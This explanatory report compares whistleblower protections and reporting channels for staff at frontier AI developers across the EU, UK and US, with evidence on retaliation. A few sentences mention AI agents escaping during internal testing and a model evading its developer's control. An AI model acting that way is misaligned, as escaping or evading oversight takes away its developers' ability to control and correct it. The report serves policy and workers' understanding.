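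In court, the engineer has to show only that she made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the company retaliated, unless the company proves that it had "duly justified grounds". California law requires the worker to prove more at first, but it then requires clear and convincing evidence from the employer. The Directive does not, so a company with a well-documented reason might find it easier to win in Paris than in California.

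The company cannot treat the report as a breach of confidentiality if the engineer reasonably believed she had to reveal the information to expose the violation. She has protection against trade secret claims on the same condition. No contract, company policy or arbitration agreement can waive these rights, so exit agreements like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop her from reporting.

The Directive protects internal reports, reports to the authorities and disclosures to the public. Privately telling an outside safety group such as METR would probably be none of these, so the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed would have had much the same difficulty claiming protection in Paris as in California.

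### What Article 87 of the AI Act adds

The Directive covers breaches of EU law only in listed areas, including product safety, transport safety, public health, consumer protection and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*) extends the Directive to reports of AI Act infringements.

EU protection against retaliation for workers who report breaches of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had already opened an online tool to receive such reports, but the Commission warned that protection would not automatically cover them before that date, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The law firm Kinstellar pointed out that some AI reports already qualified under older categories such as product safety or data protection.

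The engineer's memo now falls under Article 87. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and releasing this model without the tests would probably breach that duty.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) brought into force changes to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. It kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and does not appear to change Article 87, but it postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Those duties now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, someone who finds that a hiring system does not meet the postponed rules has no breach of them to report and must rely on another law, such as data protection law.

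The same regulation exempted high-risk AI in machinery from most of the AI Act, including Article 87. A European worker who gave a warning like Robert Gruendel's about the strength of Figure's robots would therefore have to rely on the Directive's older coverage of product safety.

### What remains outside EU protection

A danger that breaks no rule usually falls outside the Directive. The Directive also covers conduct that obeys a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, such as running a token test to satisfy the AI Act. But if a company tests its model properly, finds a danger and decides that its safeguards are good enough, an engineer who disagrees may have no breach to report. The AI Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, so a warning about agents that escape during internal testing may not qualify.

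National law can fill this gap, as it does in France. The main French whistleblower statute, passed in 2016 and widened in 2022, protects a person who reports a threat or harm to the public interest in good faith and without direct financial reward, even if no one has broken a law. The Paris engineer could therefore report the danger even if the AI Act allowed the release. A colleague in Berlin might not be protected, because Germany's 2023 act covers only listed kinds of offence and rule-breaking.

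Some member states may also not have updated their laws to reflect Article 87. The AI Act binds companies directly, but Article 87 relies on a directive, and a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private employer. If a member state's statute lists the EU laws it covers and omits the AI Act, a judge would have to decide whether Article 87 protects the worker anyway. No court appears to have decided this yet.

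### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline and kept its own law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Paris Smith's *Whistleblowing Protections* (2026) lists what a worker may report: crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, danger to health and safety, environmental damage and the concealment of any of these. Parliament added sexual harassment in April 2026. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of these and that reporting it is in the public interest.

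The health and safety heading is the most useful to AI staff because it requires neither a breach of law nor a minimum number of victims. Its weakness is that the danger must be past, present or "likely". In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. Few evaluators would say that a biological attack using their employer's model is more probable than not. The London researcher could reply that the test is whether people are likely to be endangered, not hurt, and that selling an untested model endangers them immediately. This argument is reasonable, but no tribunal appears to have considered it for AI.

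She can also report that the release would break the EU's AI Act, because the UK law covers breaches of foreign law.

Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026) notes that UK whistleblowing law covers agency workers and trainees as well as employees. Freelancers and other self-employed contractors often fall outside it, as do job applicants outside the National Health Service.

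The conditions become stricter as she moves away from her employer:

- To tell her manager or her own lawyer, she needs only the beliefs described above.
- To tell a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that ministers have put on an official list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter is within that body's remit. Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) confirms that she does not generally have to tell her employer first.
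- To tell anyone else, including a reporter, she must also not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. In addition, she must normally have told her employer or a prescribed person already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

According to the UK government's *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, a worker may also make a wider disclosure about a failure of an "exceptionally serious nature". The law does not define the phrase, so tribunals decide case by case.

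### No AI body on the official list

None of the prescribed persons listed in the November 2025 version of the UK government's *Whistleblowing* guidance is responsible for AI. Ministers added several more on 2 June 2026, but no AI body appears to be among them. The additions include the regulator of private security firms (Security Industry Authority, *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026) and the solicitors' regulator (Legal Cheek, *Trainees and paralegals among law firm staff given extra protection*, 2026).

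This matters for Google DeepMind's London staff, because the obvious place to report a dangerous test result is the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute is not on the list, so a researcher who reports to it must meet much the same conditions for protection as one who goes to a newspaper. A tribunal would probably consider the institute a more reasonable choice, but she could not be sure of that beforehand.

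The listed bodies cover parts of the problem. Ofcom regulates online services, the Information Commissioner handles personal data, and the medicines regulator covers medical devices. Health and safety law is the closest match for a danger to the public. The UK government's *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014) lists the Health and Safety Executive only for industries where it enforces that law. Local councils usually enforce it in offices, so the researcher might have to take her disclosure about biological weapons tests to her council's safety inspectors.

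A member of parliament may be a better choice, because the order lets MPs receive reports on any matter it assigns to anyone else. An MP cannot inspect the model but can question ministers about it.

### The same memo in Paris and London

| | Paris engineer | London researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Says the release would break the AI Act | Protected through Article 87 and French law | Protected as a report of a breach of a legal obligation |
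| Says the model is dangerous but lawful | Protected by French law, not by the Directive | Protected if people are "likely" to be endangered |
| Tells the EU's AI Office | Protected, even if she has told nobody else | Protected only under the conditions for wider disclosure |
| Tells a third-party evaluator | Probably not protected | Protected only under the conditions for wider disclosure |
| Tells a reporter | Protected if an authority has failed to act, or in an emergency | Protected only under the conditions for wider disclosure |
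| Has to prove about her dismissal | That she reported and then lost her job | Often, that the report was the main reason |

The London researcher is worse off with regulators, but UK law lets a worker make a wider disclosure to anyone, including a safety organisation such as METR. The US laws that might protect an evaluator generally do not cover such a conversation. She would be wise to send the memo to her manager first, since that would satisfy one of the conditions. A tribunal would still consider how the manager responded and whether she had broken a duty of confidence to someone else.

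The difference in proof could decide the outcome. Suppose the company dismisses both women, saying that they copied the release plan to their own laptops. In Paris the company has to justify the dismissal, and the engineer is not liable for copying the plan unless the copying was itself a crime. In London the tribunal asks whether the memo or the copying was the main reason for the dismissal. In 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled against a teacher who had broken into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure, because the school had disciplined him for the break-in rather than for reporting the flaw. A safety researcher who demonstrates a weakness without permission could lose a claim for the same reason.

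If the researcher wins, the tribunal can award compensation without the usual cap, no matter how briefly she worked there. She can also ask it to order the company to keep paying her until the hearing, if she applies within seven days of her dismissal.

Neither the Directive nor the 1998 act protects someone who only refuses to approve the release. The appendices of the UK government's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* report that contributors to the review suggested filling this gap. A separate UK rule protects employees who take appropriate steps to shield others from serious and imminent danger. In 1999 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this rule could cover a chef who refused to cook food he thought unfit to eat, but the danger from an untested model might not seem as imminent.

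### The reforms under consultation

The government published that review in July 2025. In November a minister, Kate Dearden, acknowledged that the law "may not be operating as effectively as intended", according to Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025). On 12 October 2026 the government opened a consultation on changing the law. It sought views on whether the listed kinds of wrongdoing cover AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026).

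A new category of protected disclosure for AI would probably help most with national security concerns. A model that helps a foreign state steal government secrets may not endanger anyone's health, and its developer may not have broken any law. For biological weapons, it would be more useful to relax the requirement that harm be "likely", so that a small chance of a very large number of deaths could count.

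Other proposals could also help AI staff. The government may stop requiring workers who report to a regulator to believe their information is substantially true, though Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) warns that this could encourage speculative allegations and burden regulators. The government also thinks there may be a strong case for protecting some self-employed people, which could extend protection to freelance testers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026), employers with 50 or more staff might have to set up reporting procedures, and dismissed workers would have 14 days to ask for continued pay.

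The UK government does not think whistleblowers need an independent body to help them, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status*. It would prefer an AI-assisted tool that directs workers to the right one of more than 90 prescribed persons. Such a tool would be of little use to an AI researcher while no prescribed person is responsible for AI.

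Ministers could add the AI Security Institute to the list without waiting for wider reform. The order that added the security regulator went before Parliament on 1 May 2026 and took effect a month later. The institute is not a regulator and could not force a company to act on a report, but it would at least understand the report, and the list already includes a charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children. The consultation on wider reform closes on 8 January 2027, and Littler's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) expects the government's response later that year.

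## Where can a worker take a concern, alone or with colleagues?

Most of the legal protections described so far depend on whom the worker tells. An employee of a frontier developer can now take a concern to several places, which differ in whether she can stay anonymous, how soon anyone must answer her, and whether the recipient can act on the danger.

### Inside the company

A worker usually starts with her manager. If that fails, she may be able to report anonymously inside the company. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to let covered employees do this when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. Under the text on FindLaw, the company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report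 accuses. According to Greenberg Traurig, employers must also tell covered employees about these rights, for example through a yearly written notice.

These deadlines can fall after a product launch. If an evaluator reported on 1 March that a model due for release on 15 March helps novices make a biological weapon, the company could send its first update on 1 April, after the release, and still comply with the law. SB 53 doesn't specify who inside the company should receive the report or set a date for finishing the investigation. LawAI notes that only a select group of employees can use the channel.

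Illinois's SB 315 has matching clauses on the internal channel and retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute, so covered staff there should have similar rights from January 2027.

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to run a reporting channel open to all employees. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Member states decide whether companies have to accept anonymous reports. The three-month deadline is slower than SB 53's monthly update, but a worker who gets no proper answer in time may be able to go public with legal protection.

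### What the companies have published

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit papers, and expanded it in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith or refuses to take part in misconduct. Staff can report to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which lets the company ask an anonymous reporter questions. They may also go to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI first.

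OpenAI's policy has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. An AI safety concern has no deadline and gets no formal investigation. Instead, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, the team may treat the matter as a business or policy decision and close it. Otherwise, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

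There is a case for this, since a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule a technical judgement, and an evaluator who loses an argument hasn't necessarily discovered wrongdoing. But a report about a dangerous model could end with a finding that the chief executive knew the test results and chose to release the model. An evaluator who believes that someone deliberately broke a safety rule should therefore say so explicitly, because OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct.

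The policy also lists "using non-approved communication channels" and mishandling restricted data as examples of misconduct. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the three researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 broke written rules, since they had used Signal. But the policy doesn't list the approved channels or explain how staff should talk to an evaluator such as METR, which the researchers had asked the company to clarify.

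Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, while other misconduct falls under unpublished internal policies. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based group that supports insiders, describes the process. Anonymous reports go through an outside service, NAVEX, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was the co-founder Jared Kaplan. Complaints about that officer go to Anthropic's president. The officer is therefore the first to judge other complaints about a policy he is responsible for.

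Anthropic has since added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Its *Voluntary Commitments* also mentions an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions.

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table is current to June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

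| Company | What the public could read | Score out of 10 | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 | No deadlines for replying |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 5.6 | No full policy in public |
| OpenAI | Its full policy | 5.4 | No stated protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 | No deadlines for replying; its AI reporting rules were still in development |
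| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | No information on protection for reports about AI safety |

The order of the top three means little because two of OpenAI's scores are questionable. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the Integrity Line appears to provide it. Correcting that score would raise OpenAI's average by about 0.25 points. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for reply deadlines that apply to misconduct but not to AI safety concerns, and removing those marks would lower the average by 0.8 points. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies. AIWI had earlier given OpenAI's leaders detailed comments on the 2024 version.

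The gap between these companies and xAI is more informative, though xAI's score is based on the previous year's survey and a missing answer counted as zero. If xAI meets SB 53's revenue threshold, it must run an anonymous channel whether or not it publishes a policy.

None of the companies publishes how many reports it receives or how many people complain of retaliation after reporting. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, according to the institute. Anthropic has promised to monitor and review its system but hadn't committed to publishing the results when AIWI assessed its policy. Without these figures, staff have to judge a channel mainly by what happened to colleagues who used it.

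Evidence from finance suggests caution about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the SEC, the US investment regulator, showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups of people, so they don't measure the risk of reporting internally. Some difference is also expected because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Still, a worker who reports internally under her own name alerts the company to the problem and also gives it the opportunity to retaliate against her.

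### Regulators

The California attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline that accepts reports of SB 53 violations and catastrophic risks. State law requires the office to keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, though it doesn't appear to require a reply. The office can act against a company that has broken the law, but has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

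It also needs staff who understand the reports. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that when someone reports that a model has evaded its developer's control, the office must be able to test whether this is true and decide what to do. The office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. One expert could sort incoming reports, but testing a frontier model would take a team and access to the model.

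The SEC accepts reports of securities violations, so a worker has to show how the company misled investors. She can stay anonymous and still claim an award if a lawyer files for her. Awards range from 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. The agency rarely tells people what it has done with their report, and its investigations can take years. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a memo from the law firm Debevoise, describes reduced enforcement and lower awards, although regulators still give priority to conduct involving AI.

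A New York City Council bill sponsored by the speaker, Julie Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that the city recovers from AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Such rewards could make up for some lost pay and equity, but they depend on a fine, so they don't help someone who reports a danger early enough to prevent a violation.

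The EU's AI Office has an online tool for reports about the AI Act. A worker can use it anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office directly supervises the developers of general-purpose models and employs technical staff, so it has more expertise than most places a worker could report to. But it can act only on breaches of EU law.

Transformer suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if the United States has no body as expert as Europe's. That would be risky for someone working in California, because SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general and to federal authorities, and no court appears to have decided whether the state's general whistleblower statute covers reports to a foreign regulator.

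### Lawyers and support groups

Outside advice is most useful before any of these steps. AIWI recommends seeing a lawyer even before raising a concern internally, because a worker's protection depends on what she has signed, what she has already said, and what procedures the company has. For example, a lawyer could advise an evaluator to report a danger in writing under SB 53 before refusing to sign a test summary, since the law protects the report better than the refusal. Conversations with her own lawyer are also confidential, unlike those with the company's compliance team.

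AIWI lists funds that offer workers free legal advice and grants towards legal costs. AIWI's *LASST* describes one of them, run by an organisation that the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024. The fund covers legal problems in the United States and is open to current and former employees, contractors and other insiders, and to people who support them, such as journalists and relatives. The funds choose their cases and set the size of each grant, so a worker can't count on the money when she decides to speak.

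*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a plain guide for lab staff to the California and EU requirements, including the protections for whistleblowers. Kodama and Chen work at METR, which also evaluates the companies concerned.

These groups have no power to investigate a model or stop its release, and not every company has welcomed them. In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 other signatories asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

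### The press

A reporter can publish a story within days and owes the source only what they have agreed. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that many of the best-known revelations about technology companies came from insiders with documents, such as Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook. Companies sometimes dismiss the source as a disgruntled employee.

A journalist's promise may not be enough to keep a worker anonymous. California's constitution prevents courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source, but it doesn't stop an employer from searching its own logs. After The Information's story on OpenAI's Astra models, investigators asked staff to unlock their personal phones. With few exceptions, US whistleblower law doesn't protect leaks to the press, and EU and UK law protect them only under certain conditions. A worker who has already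 reported to a regulator is therefore in a stronger position than one who goes to a journalist first.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Can she stay anonymous? | Reply owed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 internal channel | The company | Yes | Monthly updates | Only covered employees can use it |
| Internal channel under the EU Directive | An impartial person or department that the company chooses | Depends on the country | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback in three months | Mainly covers breaches of EU law |
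| California attorney general | State lawyers | Confidential during the initial review | None apparent | Limited expertise, and no clear mandate over lawful dangers |
| SEC | Federal investment regulator | Yes, through a lawyer if she wants an award | None | The company must have broken securities law |
| EU AI Office | EU regulator of general-purpose models | Yes | No fixed deadline apparent | Covers only breaches of EU law |
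| Lawyer or defence fund | An adviser to the worker | Confidential | Depends on the arrangement | Can't act on the danger itself |
| Reporter | A news organisation | If the reporter agrees, though the company may trace her | None | Little legal protection |

### The right to act together

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, most private-sector employees in the United States may act together "for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection", and employers may not punish them for it. This is called concerted activity, and it doesn't require a union. Two engineers who write a joint letter about their working conditions are protected, and one engineer who is trying to persuade colleagues to join her may be too. A worker punished for concerted activity has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order reinstatement and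 back pay but cannot fine the employer.

The activity has to concern the workers' own interests as employees. In 2004 the board ruled against nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had called on behalf of the patients, not about their own conditions. A group letter asking an AI company to delay a dangerous model might fail for the same reason. A letter demanding that the company not discipline anyone for reporting bad test results would be much safer, because discipline is a condition of employment. Staff might argue that a catastrophe would endanger them too, but the board does not appear to have ruled on that argument.

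Protection also depends on how workers word their criticism. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute over pay. AI workers who publicly criticise a model should therefore explain how their criticism relates to their working conditions. The right also doesn't cover giving away trade secrets.

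The act excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is someone with authority to use independent judgement in hiring, dismissing, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees, or in effectively recommending these actions. A "lead" who sets a research direction but has no authority over colleagues may still have protection, because job titles don't decide who is a supervisor. In 1974 the Supreme Court also excluded managerial employees, who make and carry out company policy. An AI company could argue that this describes a reviewer with a vote on whether to release a model. If the argument succeeded, some of the people with the most influence over safety decisions would have no right to act together, though the evaluators who report to them would.

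### Letters, coalitions and unions

In July 2026 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* counted more than 1,100 signers. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, said she had signed along with 1,385 others. She guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, which would imply a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

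The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. An Anthropic employee therefore took little risk by signing. The petition was addressed to the government and didn't ask any company to slow down on its own. It is good evidence of how widespread the worry is, but weak evidence that staff feel free to oppose their employers.

Staff organised more directly in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A New York Times story carried by The Irish Times, based on interviews with a dozen employees, describes workers meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some urged top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed.

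The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced it that week. Its size and membership don't appear to be public. If it included managers, the labour board would protect only the members who count as employees.

After the October dismissals, Mishkin jokingly suggested that lab staff "take a long lunch" to pace AI. Staff who took her literally could be at risk, because US labour law generally protects employees who strike over their working conditions, but not those who deliberately work slowly on full pay.

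At Google DeepMind in London, organising has centred on military work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff there wanted to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. British law lets a union with enough support apply for compulsory recognition, which obliges the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Recognition wouldn't give staff a say over military contracts, but British law does make it unlawful to dismiss someone for joining a union. Unlike American law, it also protects supervisors.

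An AI engineer of Palestinian heritage has filed a UK tribunal claim alleging that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google disputes his account and denies dismissing him for his opinions.

### Leaving in public

Coxon worked for three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. By his account, he raised his worries with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race" (Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*). He resigned on 8 September 2026 and posted that neither company was acting responsibly. The posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic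 Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

Coxon's warning gave his opinions about the industry and didn't rely on internal documents, so Anthropic had little reason to accuse him of a leak. It also fell outside most of the channels described above. A pre-training researcher probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53, and Coxon was objecting to the whole race to build superintelligence, which is legal.

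Two safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, announced their resignations by that Thursday, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. The following Sunday, Coxon told NBC that the companies' leaders sincerely wanted to slow down and that Congress should let them regulate themselves while it worked on longer-term rules.

On 5 October he told the New York City Council that nobody yet knew how to control any AI system, and he called for "some kind of slowdown" in frontier development. He thought an emergency "kill switch" might help only in the short term. Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

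David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's public safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's role makes his criticism harder to dismiss as an outsider's view.

### Whether safety staff should stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. Coxon's remark about complicity suggests one reason. A safety team helps a company release its next model and makes the company look responsible, even if leaders ignore the team's most serious warnings. People who leave can also criticise the company without risking their jobs, though their confidentiality agreements still bind them.

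When Mishkin announced the coalition, she acknowledged that staff might be asking whether to leave, but encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best. His case shows that a senior employee can say such things in public and keep his job, at least at Anthropic.

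A worker who leaves no longer sees test results, so her knowledge soon goes out of date. She probably also loses the internal channel under SB 53, which is for employees. If every worried evaluator resigned, the company would fill their jobs with people less likely to object, and third-party evaluators would lose the insiders who can tell them what to look for.

How much influence a worker loses by resigning depends largely on the job. A senior reviewer who can veto a training run at OpenAI gives up that power if she resigns, and the company chooses her successor. An evaluator whose findings decision-makers routinely ignore loses much less. The choice is harder for staff between these extremes, because they would need to know whether their warnings had ever changed a decision, and companies seldom tell them.

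## Does speaking up work, and what does it cost the worker?

An AI worker deciding whether to report a danger has few precedents. Most of the quantitative evidence on reporting comes from fraud and workplace safety. It suggests that reports often help uncover wrongdoing and that the people who make them often suffer for it.

### What happens to people who report

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 18% of them. According to Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), which quotes the study, in 82% of the cases with an identified employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

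The 82% figure covers fewer than 40 cases, because 18% of 216 is about 39 and some of the employees remained anonymous. It is also based on allegations, not court findings. A large fraud can ruin a company, so some colleagues who kept quiet probably lost their jobs too.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample of 30 cases from published lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation; the lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the higher one also counts every unclear case. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of them, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

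People usually become notable whistleblowers because their reports turned out to be important, and often because the employer fought back. A worker whose manager listened and fixed the problem would rarely appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. The sample therefore probably overstates how often workers who report problems suffer for it.

Surveys of ordinary workers give lower figures. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, which the CFA Institute summarises, 45% of US workers had seen wrongdoing and 65% of those reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had experienced retaliation, up from about 15% in 2009. Of those who kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

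In a group of 1,000 workers, these percentages mean that about 290 reported something and 64 said they had faced retaliation for it. A slightly larger number, about 72, stayed silent at least partly because they feared retaliation.

The survey is 15 years old, and answers depend heavily on the question asked. In a newer survey of over 1,000 US workers for Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, only 22% had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct. A third said they would not report such conduct for fear of the consequences, according to BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct*.

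These sources give figures from 22% to 82% partly because they describe different acts. Most of the workers in the 2011 survey had probably told a manager about a fairly ordinary breach, while the employees in the fraud study had exposed something that threatened the whole company. An evaluator who reports a bad test result through the usual process is closer to the first group, while one who tells a regulator that her company misled the public is closer to the second.

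### How retaliation complaints end

Workers who complain of retaliation under federal law usually go first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates these cases. The table gives totals for OSHA's published decisions from fiscal years 2018 to 2023. It shows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the aviation law separately because they matter most to AI staff. Sarbanes-Oxley covers staff of listed companies, and the proposed federal AI whistleblower act would borrow the aviation law's procedure.

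| Outcome | All laws | Sarbanes-Oxley | Aviation law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 203 (1%) | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) |
| Settled | 4,570 (24%) | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) |
| Dismissed | 10,808 (57%) | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) |
| Worker moved the case to federal court | 325 (2%) | 89 (11%) | 0 |
| Worker withdrew | 3,097 (16%) | 83 (10%) | 60 (12%) |
| Total | 19,003 | 803 | 484 |

About a quarter of complaints ended with a settlement or a finding for the worker, both of which OSHA counts as positive outcomes. Under the two laws most relevant to AI staff, the share was about a fifth. OSHA upheld only about one complaint in 94. The share it upheld was also low in 2014, when it dismissed 51% of complaints and upheld 2%, according to Safety News Alert.

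A dismissed complaint does not prove that the employer behaved well. The worker may have complained too late, worked for an employer that the law did not cover, or lacked documents that the company held. The table also leaves out the size of settlements, so a settlement of a few weeks' wages counts the same as one that gave the worker her job back.

OSHA also has few people for this work. For the 2026 fiscal year it planned to complete 2,574 whistleblower cases with the equivalent of 114 full-time staff, or about 23 cases each, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Most of these cases are about ordinary workplace safety, and an AI evaluator's complaint would require much more technical knowledge. A proposal for 2027 would cut the whistleblower staff to 76 and keep them on claims under the main workplace safety law, according to JD Supra.

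### Whether reports improve safety

Regulators depend heavily on employees. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) credited employees with uncovering 19% of cases in an earlier version of their fraud paper, compared with 16% for industry regulators and 14% for the media. Employees trigger more than half of OSHA's safety inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

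Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested what happens when reporting becomes less risky, which these shares do not show. They used large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and the number of violations and penalties also rose. The effects appeared mainly at firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely.

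If workers had been holding back only trivial complaints, the extra complaints should have led to few extra penalties. Part of the rise in penalties may come from more inspections, because inspectors may find violations that nobody had complained about. But the regulator would have missed those violations too if workers had kept quiet.

*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* examined the opposite change and found, in the words of its full title, that deterring worker complaints "worsens workplace safety". This is relevant to AI developers because many of their staff need their jobs to keep their visas.

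Companies may also benefit from internal reports. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million of them at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, the vendor that also handles Anthropic's anonymous reports. Companies faced fewer lawsuits when more employees used the system, reports were more detailed, and managers followed up more often, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

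In a summary of their research, Stubben and Welch (2018) write that more reports of theft, harassment or financial manipulation do not necessarily mean that a company has more problems. An AI company that published a high number of safety reports might therefore look worse than its rivals only because its staff trusted the reporting system more. This gives companies a reason to keep the figures private, but also a reason for all of them to publish at the same time.

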